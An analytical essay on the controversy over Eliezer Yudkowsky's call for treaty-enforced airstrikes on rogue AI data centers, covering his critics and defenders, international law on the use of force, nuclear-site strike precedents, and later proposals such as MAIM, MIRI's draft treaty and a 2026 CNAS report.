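In *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, Solana agreed with parts of the essay. He thought it was dangerous and stupid to build something nobody understands, wanted much more openness from AI companies, and accepted that nobody could predict what a sufficiently advanced AI would do. But he thought this unpredictability made human extinction a guess. Yudkowsky had given the example that an AI might reach the physical world by emailing DNA sequences to a laboratory, which Solana dismissed as magic. He concluded that "the only non-speculative violence in this scenario" was the violence Yudkowsky had just justified.

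The airstrike is speculative too, since it would require a treaty that Yudkowsky never expected governments to sign. Solana's point is stronger as one about evidence, because people have seen what bombs do but have never seen a superhuman AI. He compared the fear of AI to the physicist Edward Teller's suggestion in 1942 that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Another physicist, Arthur Compton, argued that even a minuscule chance of this was reason to stop. The work continued, and in Solana's words, "now we have nuclear power". The example is less reassuring than he makes it sound, because the physicists went ahead after calculating that the atmosphere would not burn, and nobody has a similar calculation for superhuman AI.

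Solana also doubted that Yudkowsky believed his own prediction, and compared him to opponents of abortion who call it murder. Solana had only ever believed the ones who planted pipe bombs at clinics, because he thought anyone who really believed a building down the block was a factory for killing babies would do the same. Yudkowsky, by contrast, mostly went on podcasts. Solana did not expect him to take up arms against engineers, but thought plenty of unstable people were looking for a reason to do something terrible. He ended by telling Yudkowsky to stop, warning him, "You're going to get someone killed."

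Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, pointed out that Solana was arguing both that Yudkowsky must not believe what he writes if he is peaceful, and that he is to blame if other people believe it and turn violent. Both claims can be true, since readers can take a writer's alarm more seriously than he does. But the first assumes that a sincere believer would attack AI engineers.

Yudkowsky disputed that assumption at length in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, posted on 13 April 2026. He asks how certain you would have to be that your child had terminal cancer before you started killing puppies, and answers that your certainty makes no difference because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. Similarly, he argues that if somebody attacked one AI company, the others would carry on. Opponents of abortion can count a ban in one state as a real success, but he thinks that stopping one data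 center would save nobody. He adds that people who feared nuclear war after 1945 worked to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and did not attack the owners of uranium mines to prove their sincerity.

This answers Solana's test of sincerity well, but it is a weaker guarantee against violence, because a desperate person might disagree about what works or think a short delay was worth having.

Solana didn't rule out force either. He wrote that if someone showed him real evidence of an approaching apocalypse, he might be willing to say "okay, maybe bomb the nerds". This was partly a joke, but it fits the rest of his article, where his main disagreement with Yudkowsky was over the evidence.

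### Andreessen and Torres

Andreessen published his defense of AI on the website of his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, described it as a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words and dated it to 6 June. Andreessen wrote of "true believers" in killer AI whose demands ranged from a ban on development to "military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war". He thought their theory was unscientific because nobody could say what would disprove it. He said he would question their motives, which he normally avoided doing, because they were also "already calling for physical violence".

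Andreessen then argued that AI risk had become a cult, and that cults have trouble staying clear of violence and death. In support, he quoted Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of society, and inserted his own examples in brackets. One was "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI", which Yudkowsky had not proposed and had explicitly rejected two months earlier. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so he had an interest in the outcome as well.

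Elsewhere in the manifesto, Andreessen lists "incitements to real world violence" among the few kinds of speech that virtually every society forbids. He didn't ask anyone to suppress the TIME essay, so he was presumably using "calling for physical violence" in a looser sense.

Torres objected to the values behind the proposal. Torres had promoted longtermism for about a decade before becoming one of the best-known critics of this view, which holds that shaping the far future is among the most important things people can do. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres argues that longtermism, effective altruism and rationalism belong to a family of ideologies that promise a near-infinitely valuable future in space. If the future is worth that much, believers can justify almost any sacrifice in the present.

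The main evidence was a deleted tweet in which Yudkowsky said that enough people should survive to form "a viable reproductive population". Torres took 40,000 as a cautious estimate of that number, subtracted it from a world population of about 8.05 billion, and concluded that Yudkowsky would allow more than eight billion people to die. This does follow from the tweet, but that is the most deaths he would tolerate, and he neither expected nor proposed anything like it. Torres acknowledged that Yudkowsky had proposed only conventional strikes, but asked what difference that made if they led to nuclear war.

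Torres also compared the essay to a thought experiment by the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, in which the CIA tells the president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity with a doomsday weapon. A president who cared only about expected value might destroy all of Germany with nuclear weapons. Torres found this "eerily similar" to Yudkowsky's position. Both cases involve risking enormous harm to prevent extinction, but they have little else in common. Yudkowsky wants to hit one building with conventional weapons, after the country that owns it has been warned, and he thinks the danger is close to certain.

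A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* also worried that a prominent member of the community wanted governments to commit in advance to strikes on other countries. The commenter thought it was therefore time to take the warnings about naive utilitarianism seriously. The commenter used that term to mean doing something that sounds crazy because a quick calculation of expected value favors it.

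Asterisk's reply to Torres, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, takes its title from Torres's acronym for these ideologies. It says the case for calling them dangerous rests mainly on their followers' fondness for wild thought experiments. That fairly describes much of Torres's evidence, including the German lunatic. But the objection doesn't apply to the TIME essay, because Yudkowsky proposed the airstrike as a policy rather than as a thought experiment.

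One of Torres's two pieces of evidence about violence by individuals was the minutes of a private AI safety workshop held in Berkeley in late 2022. Suggestions at the workshop included "be Ted Kaczynski" (the American who killed three people with homemade bombs) and killing all AI researchers. Torres admitted that it was unclear how serious anyone was, and one of the suggestions ended in "lol". MIRI was not directly involved in the workshop, though one of the workshop's organizers later worked at MIRI. The workshop took place months before the TIME essay, so the essay can't have inspired the suggestions.

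The other was Yudkowsky's reply when asked whether he would have supported bombing the Wuhan laboratory that was studying pathogens in 2019. He put the chance that the laboratory had caused the pandemic at about 50%. Imagining that he had gone back in time with knowledge of the pandemic, he said he probably would if he could keep it secret, "and then throw up a lot". He thought a public bombing would not be worth the damage to his credibility on AI, and added that he could think of better uses for a time machine. The objection he gave was to losing credibility, not to breaking the law, which makes it harder to believe that he rejects all unlawful violence on principle. However, his reply is not evidence of what he asked for in TIME.

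### The defense: all law rests on force

Yudkowsky had anticipated the accusation. On 10 February 2023, almost seven weeks before the essay, he wrote on Twitter that there seemed to be a campaign to "FAKE the story" that alignment researchers advocated violence. When pressed, he explained that by violence he meant individuals initiating force, and that he still wanted police officers to exist. He also favored an international ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, using military force to close the laboratories if necessary, and said he would back a similar treaty against large AI training runs. The TIME essay was consistent with this earlier position, though far more people read it.

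In his addendum of 30 March, Yudkowsky defended himself by citing two writers he had grown up admiring. George Orwell thought that totalitarian governments won support for brutal policies by describing mass graves in vague euphemisms. Robert Heinlein, the science fiction writer, thought it undignified for unarmed citizens to feel morally superior to the police and soldiers who protected them. Yudkowsky had learned from both to admit that politics rests on force. He argued that people who defy a law go to jail, where guards may shoot them if they try to escape, and that enforcing a treaty may mean sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people outright.

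Yudkowsky was angry that self-described libertarians had quoted his call for a treaty as a call for violence when he had only been frank about the force needed to uphold it. They were welcome to argue that the treaty didn't justify that force. He also distinguished lawful from unlawful force, and he thought people have this distinction in mind when they use the word "violence". Someone who says they oppose violence doesn't usually mean that nobody may punch a mugger or that all taxes should end. Yudkowsky dislikes laws that restrict new housing, and he admits they rest on force like any other law. But he would not endorse shooting a city councilor who enforces them, and he thinks the gunman would be misusing language to say the councilor had been violent first.

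He did not claim that lawful force is always right or unlawful force always wrong, and mentioned John Brown, who took up arms against American slavery, as a possible exception. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he also argued that a well-run state uses force in ways that people can predict and avoid. People who pay their taxes, for example, know that nobody will shoot them for not paying. He acknowledged that a bullet does the same harm whoever fires it, but argued that people can live more safely if the threats against them come from a few known sources with rules they can learn.

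Mowshowitz made much the same argument about the phrase "call for violence". He wrote that people commonly use it to mean a call for unlawful acts that no state has approved, "or for launching a war or specific other imminent violent act". He distinguished this from calling for a treaty that governments would use force to uphold as a last resort. In his view, the threat of an airstrike would be meant to deter people from building the data center, just as a bank's armed guards are meant to deter robbers.

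He thought critics did some harm by blurring this distinction. If a proposal for an international treaty counts as a call for violence, then condemning calls for violence is no longer a clear way to tell people not to attack a laboratory. This seems right, but his definition also helps the critics, because it includes calls for launching a war, and an airstrike on another country is hard to separate from that.

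### The dispute on LessWrong

Yudkowsky's readers argued about the phrase as soon as the essay appeared on LessWrong. One wrote that it was "not in any way a call for violence or even military escalation", because treaties with clear rules and firm enforcement generally make fighting less likely. Another replied that it was "absolutely a call for violence", because the target was a country outside the agreement, so bombing it would not be enforcing an agreement against it. This reader thought that threatening to bomb such a country if it collects too many chips is as plainly violent as a robber demanding "your money or your life", and that supporters should admit they thought the violence was justified.

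A third reader called the essay a call for preemptive war. This reader argued that advocating the 2003 invasion of Iraq was unambiguously a call for violence, even though supporters called the invasion self-defense and many respectable people advocated it. "Preventive" would be more exact in both cases, since a preemptive attack responds to an imminent threat and a preventive attack to a more distant one. Someone objected that a strike on one compound isn't a war, but that would depend largely on how the other country responded.

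Someone asked whether proposing the death penalty for a crime was also a call for violence. The reader who had made the comparison with robbery said yes, particularly if people were already committing the crime. That reader soon tired of arguing about words and gave a description that both sides could probably accept: Yudkowsky wanted states to jointly destroy large GPU clusters if other states defied them, and he accepted that this might kill people, or even lead to a nuclear war that killed millions, because he thought AI would otherwise kill everyone.

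Another member agreed that readers should face up to this, but worried that people who heard only that Yudkowsky had "advocated violence" would imagine something like one country bombing data centers on its own, and would never hear about the coalition or the treaty.

### Who would act, when, and with what right?

The participants used the word "violence" to cover at least four separate questions: who would use force, when, whether the target had agreed to the rule, and whether the force would be legal.

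Yudkowsky addresses the essay's list of measures to governments, and only governments make treaties, receive intelligence reports and send bombers. He never asks private individuals to attack anyone, though he doesn't explicitly tell them not to.

The essay called for an airstrike only if countries had first made an agreement and a country outside it then started building a GPU cluster. No such agreement existed in March 2023, so nobody could have carried out the proposal when it was published. The second condition was much closer to being met, because companies in many countries were already building clusters. Yudkowsky himself made little use of these conditions as a defense, because he thought threatening force was morally close to using it.

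The comparison with ordinary law fails here because the target is a country that has not agreed to the rule. Tax law applies to citizens whether or not they like it, but a treaty, as Yudkowsky conceded, normally binds only the countries that sign it. His later test, that people should be able to predict and avoid the force, only partly answers this objection. The holdout's government could avoid the strike by not building the cluster, but the technicians on duty there might have no such choice, and neither would anyone killed in retaliation.

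It is unclear whether the strike would be lawful. Yudkowsky calls it lawful force, but an agreement among allies doesn't by itself give them a right to bomb a country outside it. One LessWrong member had imagined the great powers acting through the UN Security Council, which can authorize the use of force, but Yudkowsky doesn't mention the council in the essay. Without its authorization, the allies would probably have to claim self-defense against an AI that had not yet been built.

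The table compares his proposal with some others that people might or might not call violent.

| Proposal | Who acts | When | Does a rule already bind the target? | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The essay's airstrike | Governments | If a country outside the agreement builds a cluster | No | Uncertain |
| A death-penalty law | One government | After a future crime and a trial | Yes | Usually clear |
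| A sanctions regime | Governments | At once, or after a breach | Sometimes | Usually clear |
| The call to invade Iraq in 2003 | Governments | At once | Yes, UN resolutions on its weapons | Widely disputed |
| Bombing an abortion clinic | An individual | At once | No | None |

Few people would say that a legislator who proposes the death penalty for murder is calling for violence, but many more would if the crime were leaving Islam, one of the LessWrong reader's examples. People's choice of words seems to depend partly on whether they think the punishment is deserved, which probably explains much of the argument about the essay. Its proposal looks like a law against mass murder to readers who think a large training run might kill everyone, but like a threat to bomb people for writing software to those who think the run will produce a better chatbot.

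Sanctions can kill more people than a missile aimed at one building and, as Yudkowsky noted, can starve families. Yet people rarely describe a demand for sanctions as a call for violence, perhaps because they define violence by whether someone fires a weapon, as in an airstrike, rather than by how many people die.

The Iraq comparison is the hardest for Yudkowsky's defenders to answer. The strike he proposed would be much smaller than an invasion and would happen only under certain conditions. But UN resolutions already required Iraq to give up its banned weapons, while a country that stayed outside his proposed agreement would have broken no rule binding on it. If urging the invasion was a call for violence, urging governments to commit to this strike seems to be at least a conditional one.

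### Which accusations hold up?

The accusation that Yudkowsky urged individuals to attack AI companies is false. The essay would also fail the American legal test for incitement, which requires that a speaker intend to produce imminent lawless action and be likely to succeed. Andreessen's phrase "already calling for physical violence" is misleading because the essay proposed bombing only after governments had agreed on a treaty and a country had defied it. Solana's summary, in which Yudkowsky would "airstrike any country that attempts to build new GPU clusters", also leaves out the treaty, although Solana quoted the original sentences further down.

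The LessWrong critics were right, however, that the essay advocates military attacks on countries that have agreed to nothing. The distinction between states and individuals doesn't answer them, because they never said Yudkowsky was inciting individuals. Calling the essay "a conditional call for preventive war" would be harsh but defensible, at least if the target was a country able to fight back. Yudkowsky has praised Orwell for attacking euphemism, so he could hardly object to harsh wording in itself. He reasonably complains that the word "violence" on its own makes a treaty sound like terrorism by an individual.

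Solana's warning is different because it is a prediction about readers. An essay addressed only to governments can still persuade someone that the engineers down the street are about to kill their children. There was a small sign of this at the time in another LessWrong discussion, where a commenter argued that nonviolent movements usually do better but added that "violent activity may be rational" for someone sure enough that doom was near.

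Yudkowsky thought his critics were themselves making violence more likely. In the addendum of 30 March, he wrote that treating a call for law as a call for violence "may even encourage actual terrorism". He didn't explain how, but an unstable person who hears from critics that a leading thinker has endorsed violence might take it as permission. In April 2026, after an attack on Sam Altman's home, the two sides again accused each other of putting lives at risk.

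## Is military enforcement of an AI treaty extreme by the standards of arms control?

Military enforcement of an AI treaty is extreme by the written rules of arms control. The main arms control treaties don't allow their members to bomb a country that never joined, and the UN Charter forbids most strikes of this kind. In practice, though, Israel and the United States have between them bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran to keep those countries from building nuclear weapons, and the diplomatic consequences were fairly mild. A readiness to do the same to a country that already has nuclear weapons has no precedent.

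### What the treaties provide

The usual model for an AI treaty is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China). The other members promised not to acquire any, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). If the inspectors find a problem, the agency's board of 35 countries can declare the country in breach and refer the case to the UN Security Council. The treaty contains no penalties, so what happens next depends on the Council.

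A member can also leave the NPT on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions and ordered it to give up its weapons, but it kept them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so they didn't violate the treaty by building nuclear weapons (Israel has never confirmed that it has any).

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is weaker still because it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can file a complaint asking the Security Council to investigate. The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons program for years after joining, and no country used force to stop it. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program in 1992. Russia filed the first formal complaint with the Council in 2022, accusing the United States and Ukraine, but only Russia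 and China voted for an investigation.

An agreement backed by an announced threat of airstrikes is clearly unusual compared with these treaties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) partly concede this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the latest version of MIRI's draft treaty. They write that similar agreements often leave the possibility of force implicit, and that they made it explicit because they think deterrence is central to making theirs work.

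Some treaties allow force against their own members. The African Union's founding act of 2000 allows it to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity, but its members agreed to that in advance. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty generally creates no obligations for a country without its consent. One reader of the TIME essay objected in 2023 that the only treaties they knew of that allowed force against a non-member were defense pacts such as NATO, which apply only after the non-member has attacked.

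### When does the UN Charter allow force?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against any state. The ban on threats matters because Yudkowsky wanted governments to announce their policy well in advance, in the hope that they would never have to carry out an airstrike. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful whenever using it would be unlawful. So if the airstrike would be illegal, the announcement probably would be too, even if every country complied.

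The UN Charter's ban on the use of force has two main exceptions. Under Chapter VII, the Security Council can decide that something threatens international peace and then order sanctions or authorize military action. This takes nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members, the same five countries that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons. The Council's decisions bind every UN member, including countries that refused to join a particular treaty. The Council used this power when it ordered North Korea to disarm.

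A Security Council resolution would be the soundest legal basis for a worldwide halt. If the five permanent members shared Yudkowsky's fear, they could have the Council forbid large training runs everywhere and authorize an airstrike on a country that refused to comply. In his North Korean example, the United States and China act together and would have a reasonable chance of getting the votes. But the Council could do nothing if the country refusing were China, Russia or the United States, or one that any of them wanted to protect.

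The other exception is Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments think this also covers an attack that is about to happen. The traditional test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837 because rebels in Canada were using it. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that the need for self-defense had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A half-built data center would fall far short of that test.

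Some lawyers favor a looser test. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed that governments also consider how probable an attack is, how much damage it would do and whether they will get another chance to stop it. He was writing about terrorists and other armed groups, but Yudkowsky's case is stronger under this test because, if he is right, the damage would be total and there would be no second chance to prevent it.

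Even so, the people building the data center would presumably be trying to make a product or gain an advantage over other countries, not planning an attack. The danger would come from losing control of what they made, so self-defense would have to be broadened to cover a possible accident. A coalition couldn't solve this by authorizing force in its own treaty, because under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a country's Charter obligations override those under any other agreement.

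### From Osirak to Iran

On 7 June 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, an unfinished French-built reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel called the attack self-defense, arguing that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. Twelve days later, the UN Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 487, which condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter but imposed no sanctions. The United States voted for the resolution, but its main penalty against Israel was to delay the delivery of some fighter jets for about two months.

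In his note of 31 March 2023, Yudkowsky cited Israel's raid on Osirak as a precedent for striking a country outside an agreement. He argued that without the raid, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The reader who had raised NATO thought Israel had made the right decision, but replied that an unlawful attack that no treaty had approved could not serve as a precedent. The two meant different things by "precedent". Osirak shows that a government will carry out such a strike and can escape serious penalties, but it doesn't make the next strike any more legal.

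Historians also disagree about whether the attack worked. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, argued in 2011 that it turned a drifting program into a much larger and more secret effort to build a bomb. A country that lost a data center might react the same way, though it would first have to replace thousands of chips while other governments watched the supply.

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in eastern Syria that American intelligence later identified as a reactor built with North Korean help. The attack drew hardly any protest, and the Security Council did not condemn it. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and quickly cleared the site, and Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018. Mohamed ElBaradei, who ran the IAEA, complained that nobody had given his inspectors the evidence before Israel bombed the site, when they could still have checked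 it. The agency concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor.

Iraq is a more complicated case because the Security Council had ordered it to disarm after the 1991 Gulf War. Scher and colleagues cite Operation Desert Fox, a 1998 bombing campaign by the United States and Britain that followed Iraq's obstruction of UN inspectors. The two countries went much further in 2003, when they invaded. The Council had given Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply in November 2002, and they argued that this and older resolutions authorized the war. Most of the Council disagreed, and UN secretary-general Kofi Annan later called the invasion illegal. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of the banned weapons. One critic of the TIME essay feared that its airstrike clause would lead to this kind of mistake.

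Iran has faced almost every enforcement method short of invasion. Scher and colleagues list the UN sanctions; Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used to wreck many of Iran's uranium centrifuges; and the airstrikes of June 2025. Israel began those strikes on 13 June, a day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. On 22 June the United States bombed three sites, including the underground enrichment plant at Fordow, and told the Security Council it was acting in collective self-defense.

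Russia and China condemned the 2025 strikes, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called the American attack a dangerous escalation. The G7 governments affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. The UN Security Council passed no resolution like the one condemning the attack on Osirak. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, then suspended its cooperation with the inspectors. By the end of February 2026 it was at war with the United States and Israel again, which suggests that the bombing had done little to resolve the conflict.

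Yudkowsky's defenders can point out that Israel acted alone and without warning at Osirak and in Syria, whereas he wanted a broad alliance to warn the holdout first. But these cases also weaken their argument, because Iraq, Syria and Iran had all joined the NPT and promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the country in the TIME essay has made no such promise about AI.

### Attacks on data centers in 2026

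Bombing data centers was hypothetical until the first days of the 2026 war with Iran. According to The Intercept (2026), Iran's Revolutionary Guards attacked Amazon's sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones, the first deliberate military attack on private data centers. Moffet and Travers (2026) add in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on 5 March.

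None of this was related to a halt on AI. According to Georgia Tech, the Revolutionary Guards claimed that the sites supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. The evidence for that is thin. The legal site Just Security found no public report that the United States was using data centers in the Gulf for the war, and noted that the US military would normally need special authorization to store data there. Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech* suggests that the data centers may have been targeted because they are expensive and important to local economies, much like power stations or oil facilities.

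During a war, the laws of armed conflict determine which buildings countries may attack, and a data center that serves an army can be a lawful target. The airstrike Yudkowsky described would come in peacetime, so the coalition would first have to justify using force at all.

The attacks show how exposed data centers are. A few drones were enough to disrupt apps and banking services in the region, and Amazon advised its customers to move their work elsewhere. Striking a rogue data center that only trained AI would affect few outside users, but striking one that also ran hospital records or a country's payments would do much more harm. Yudkowsky doesn't distinguish between them in the essay.

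### Striking a country with nuclear weapons

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other countries bombed their nuclear sites. Governments have also considered attacking stronger opponents. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It decided against this even though China did not yet have a bomb. The Soviet Union considered a similar attack in 1969, after China had tested a bomb, and did not carry it out either.

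Countries have used conventional weapons against nuclear-armed states for other reasons. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, Ukraine has been hitting targets inside Russia since 2022, and India and Pakistan struck each other's air bases in May 2025. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) lists Russia among the places where data centers have been attacked. None of these attacks led to a nuclear exchange. So a conventional strike on a nuclear-armed country would not necessarily start a nuclear war, and Yudkowsky's guess that North Korea would hold back is not absurd.

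But these are weak grounds for confidence. Those attacks took place during wars, when both sides had some idea of what the other would tolerate. A coalition that bombed a nuclear power's most important data center in peacetime would be trying to take away something that country's leaders might consider vital to its future. The coalition would also be committed to bombing again if they rebuilt. No government has tried this, so nobody knows how the other side would respond.

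### Deterrence without a treaty

Two years after the TIME essay, three much better-connected people proposed that states threaten each other's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies data to AI companies. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, describes a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

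The reasoning starts with a country racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task. Losing control of the system would endanger everyone, while keeping control might let the country dominate all others. Its rivals have reason to fear both outcomes, so they will try to disable the project before it succeeds. If every government knows this, none should expect to win the race, and they may all hold back.

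Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalating series of possible attacks. It starts with spying, followed by covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often. An open cyberattack on a data center's cooling or power supply is next, followed by kinetic attacks (physical strikes on data centers or their power plants) and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. They think kinetic attacks are "likely unnecessary" because sabotage would usually be enough. In case it isn't, they advise building large data centers far from cities to limit the damage.

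They present much of this as a description of how rival powers will behave anyway, but they also recommend that states get better at sabotaging AI projects with cyberattacks and make it widely known that they are ready to use the whole escalation ladder. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium partly because they think countries will break a treaty that has no threat of force behind it. Yudkowsky had made much the same point about a treaty without an airstrike clause.

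MAIM is less strict than the halt in most respects. Ordinary AI services could continue, and "Superintelligence Strategy" describes the standoff as unlikely to last for decades. MAIM also requires less agreement, which makes it more dangerous in one way. Under Yudkowsky's plan, a coalition adopts and announces a rule, while MAIM leaves each government to decide for itself when another country's project has become intolerable. The obvious targets are the United States and China, both of which have nuclear weapons.

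*Against racing to AGI* (2025), an academic paper that also opposes an AI race, criticizes *Superintelligence Strategy* on this point, objecting that such threats could lead to military escalation. It argues that companies will probably get better at protecting their projects from hackers and saboteurs. If they succeed, governments will have only missiles left to threaten each other with, which the paper considers dangerously unstable.

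### The Stokes report

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes, who had worked on national security in the Obama administration. The report's summary is cautious. Stokes doubts that building AGI would automatically make a country dominant, and he wants the United States to set up diplomatic channels with China about AI. He also recommends an exercise in which officials work out when and how they might try to keep China from building AGI. If China builds it first, he wants the United States to be ready to steal the technology.

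Press accounts of the full report were much more dramatic, saying that Stokes wanted the US government to consider military strikes on the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI, including preventive strikes before China had finished it. They quoted him as writing that data centers "can be bombed with conventional munitions", though he added that doing so would cross a major threshold in relations with China. At an online event a week after the report came out, he said the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies should start working out what evidence they would need to justify such measures.

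Stokes asked the government only to study an option, but that option is in some ways harsher than Yudkowsky's. The target would definitely be a nuclear power. There would be no treaty and no offer to stop American research in return. The purpose would be at least partly to keep the United States ahead, so China could not make itself safe by accepting the same limits as everyone else.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose an alternative to threatening attacks in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, published by the research organization RAND. They would make the country's AI industry more resilient, so that a rival has less to gain from starting a conflict over AI.

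### MIRI's draft and the 2025 book

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeated the demand for enforcement in a slightly softer form. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* reports that they wanted to ban anyone from owning more than eight of the most advanced GPUs without oversight. Under their proposal, an international coalition would destroy rogue data centers through "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes", even at the risk of nuclear war. The word "conventional" removes the ambiguity that caused so much trouble in 2023, and airstrikes are now one of three methods.

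MIRI's draft agreement is far more detailed. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (individual calculations), somewhat less than several well-known models of 2025 required. It would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) outside monitored sites. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000.

Article XII of the draft allows members to take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Members may take them when there is credible evidence that a state or another actor is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. They are a last resort, so except in an emergency, members must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. A strike must be necessary and proportionate. The attacker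 must publicly state its targets and what would make it stop, and it may not use the strike as an excuse to take territory or change a government.

These rules answer several objections to the essay. Yudkowsky wrote only that a country was "building a GPU cluster", while the draft requires evidence that someone is trying to make superintelligence. The draft also specifies what should come before an attack and when the attack should end. But it covers countries that never joined and describes them as violating the agreement, so it has the same legal problem as the essay.

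The draft also lets a single member decide to attack, and the agreement's Executive Council reviews the decision only afterward. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, which are also the countries most able to carry out such a strike. Members promise not to retaliate against a proper Protective Action or treat it as aggression, but a country outside the agreement, which is the most likely to want to retaliate, has made no such promise.

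The draft bases its legal case on Article 51, which it interprets as possibly requiring "pre-emptive actions" to stop the development of superintelligence. Most international lawyers would probably call these actions preventive and reject the argument. An earlier version, *Article XII* on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, makes the same argument in nearly the same words.

The website's draft would also leave a reluctant country little room. Under its *Article I*, countries that stay out may not own the chips or factories needed for advanced AI. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* requires members to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop advanced AI work in countries outside the treaty. A member can leave, but *Article XV* requires a year's notice and cooperation with inspectors, who must certify that the country will be unable to build dangerous AI after it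 leaves. These exit terms are far stricter than the NPT's, and seem designed to stop a country from leaving and then building what the treaty bans, as North Korea did with nuclear weapons.

The table sets the five proposals side by side.

| Proposal | Who acts | Target | Trigger | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME essay, 2023 | Allied governments | A rogue data center, including one in a nuclear-armed country | Intelligence that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster | None given beyond the agreement itself |
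| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Any rival state | An AI project, with data centers hit only if sabotage fails | A bid for dominance, or a serious risk of losing control | None; they argue from national survival |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's book, 2025 | An international coalition | A rogue data center | Work outside the agreed controls | An international agreement |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Any member | AI hardware and sites, in member countries or outside | Credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence | Self-defense under Article 51, and the agreement |
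| Stokes's report for CNAS, 2026 | The United States | Chinese data centers, according to press accounts | China close to AGI, or already in possession of it | None reported for strikes |

### Were the security proposals called extremist?

They had critics. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, called the idea of striking Chinese data centers "the height of recklessness" and warned that it could start a war between nuclear powers. Readers on internet forums mocked Stokes as a warmonger. But Hartung was criticizing the idea as bad policy, which is common in Washington, and the criticism in *Against racing to AGI* is an ordinary academic disagreement about whether deterrence would be stable. Neither resembles Marc Andreessen's claim that people who worry about AI belong to a cult that is calling for violence.

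By the end of 2025, some people in Washington were treating the use of force as a normal part of the debate. In The Dispatch, CNAS (2025) described a range of views on AGI, from a government crash program to build it to "military preemption" to make sure nobody could. The article recommended humility about both and did not rule out preemption.

The proposals were treated differently partly because their content differed. Hendrycks and colleagues expected sabotage to make missiles unnecessary, and Stokes asked for an exercise. Yudkowsky told governments to be willing to bomb data centers, then in the next paragraph ranked preventing extinction above preventing nuclear war. But his plan included a treaty that also bound the countries enforcing it, which should have made it less alarming than an American strike to stay ahead of China.

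The writers' backgrounds probably also affected the reaction. People expect a former White House official to consider military strikes, and Schmidt had spent years advising the Pentagon. Yudkowsky had no government experience and was writing for the general public in a magazine. He also wrote as if he were frightened, while a think tank can list the same airstrike among its recommendations.

The goal may have mattered more than any of these. Stokes wants the United States to keep competing, and Hendrycks and colleagues want it to make more chips and build AI weapons. Yudkowsky wanted to close the industry, which gave investors like Andreessen a reason to fight him whatever he said about airstrikes. The reception of his book hints at this, as a subtitle in Reason called it "an extreme proposal to effectively outlaw promising AI progress", applying "extreme" to the ban rather than the bombing.

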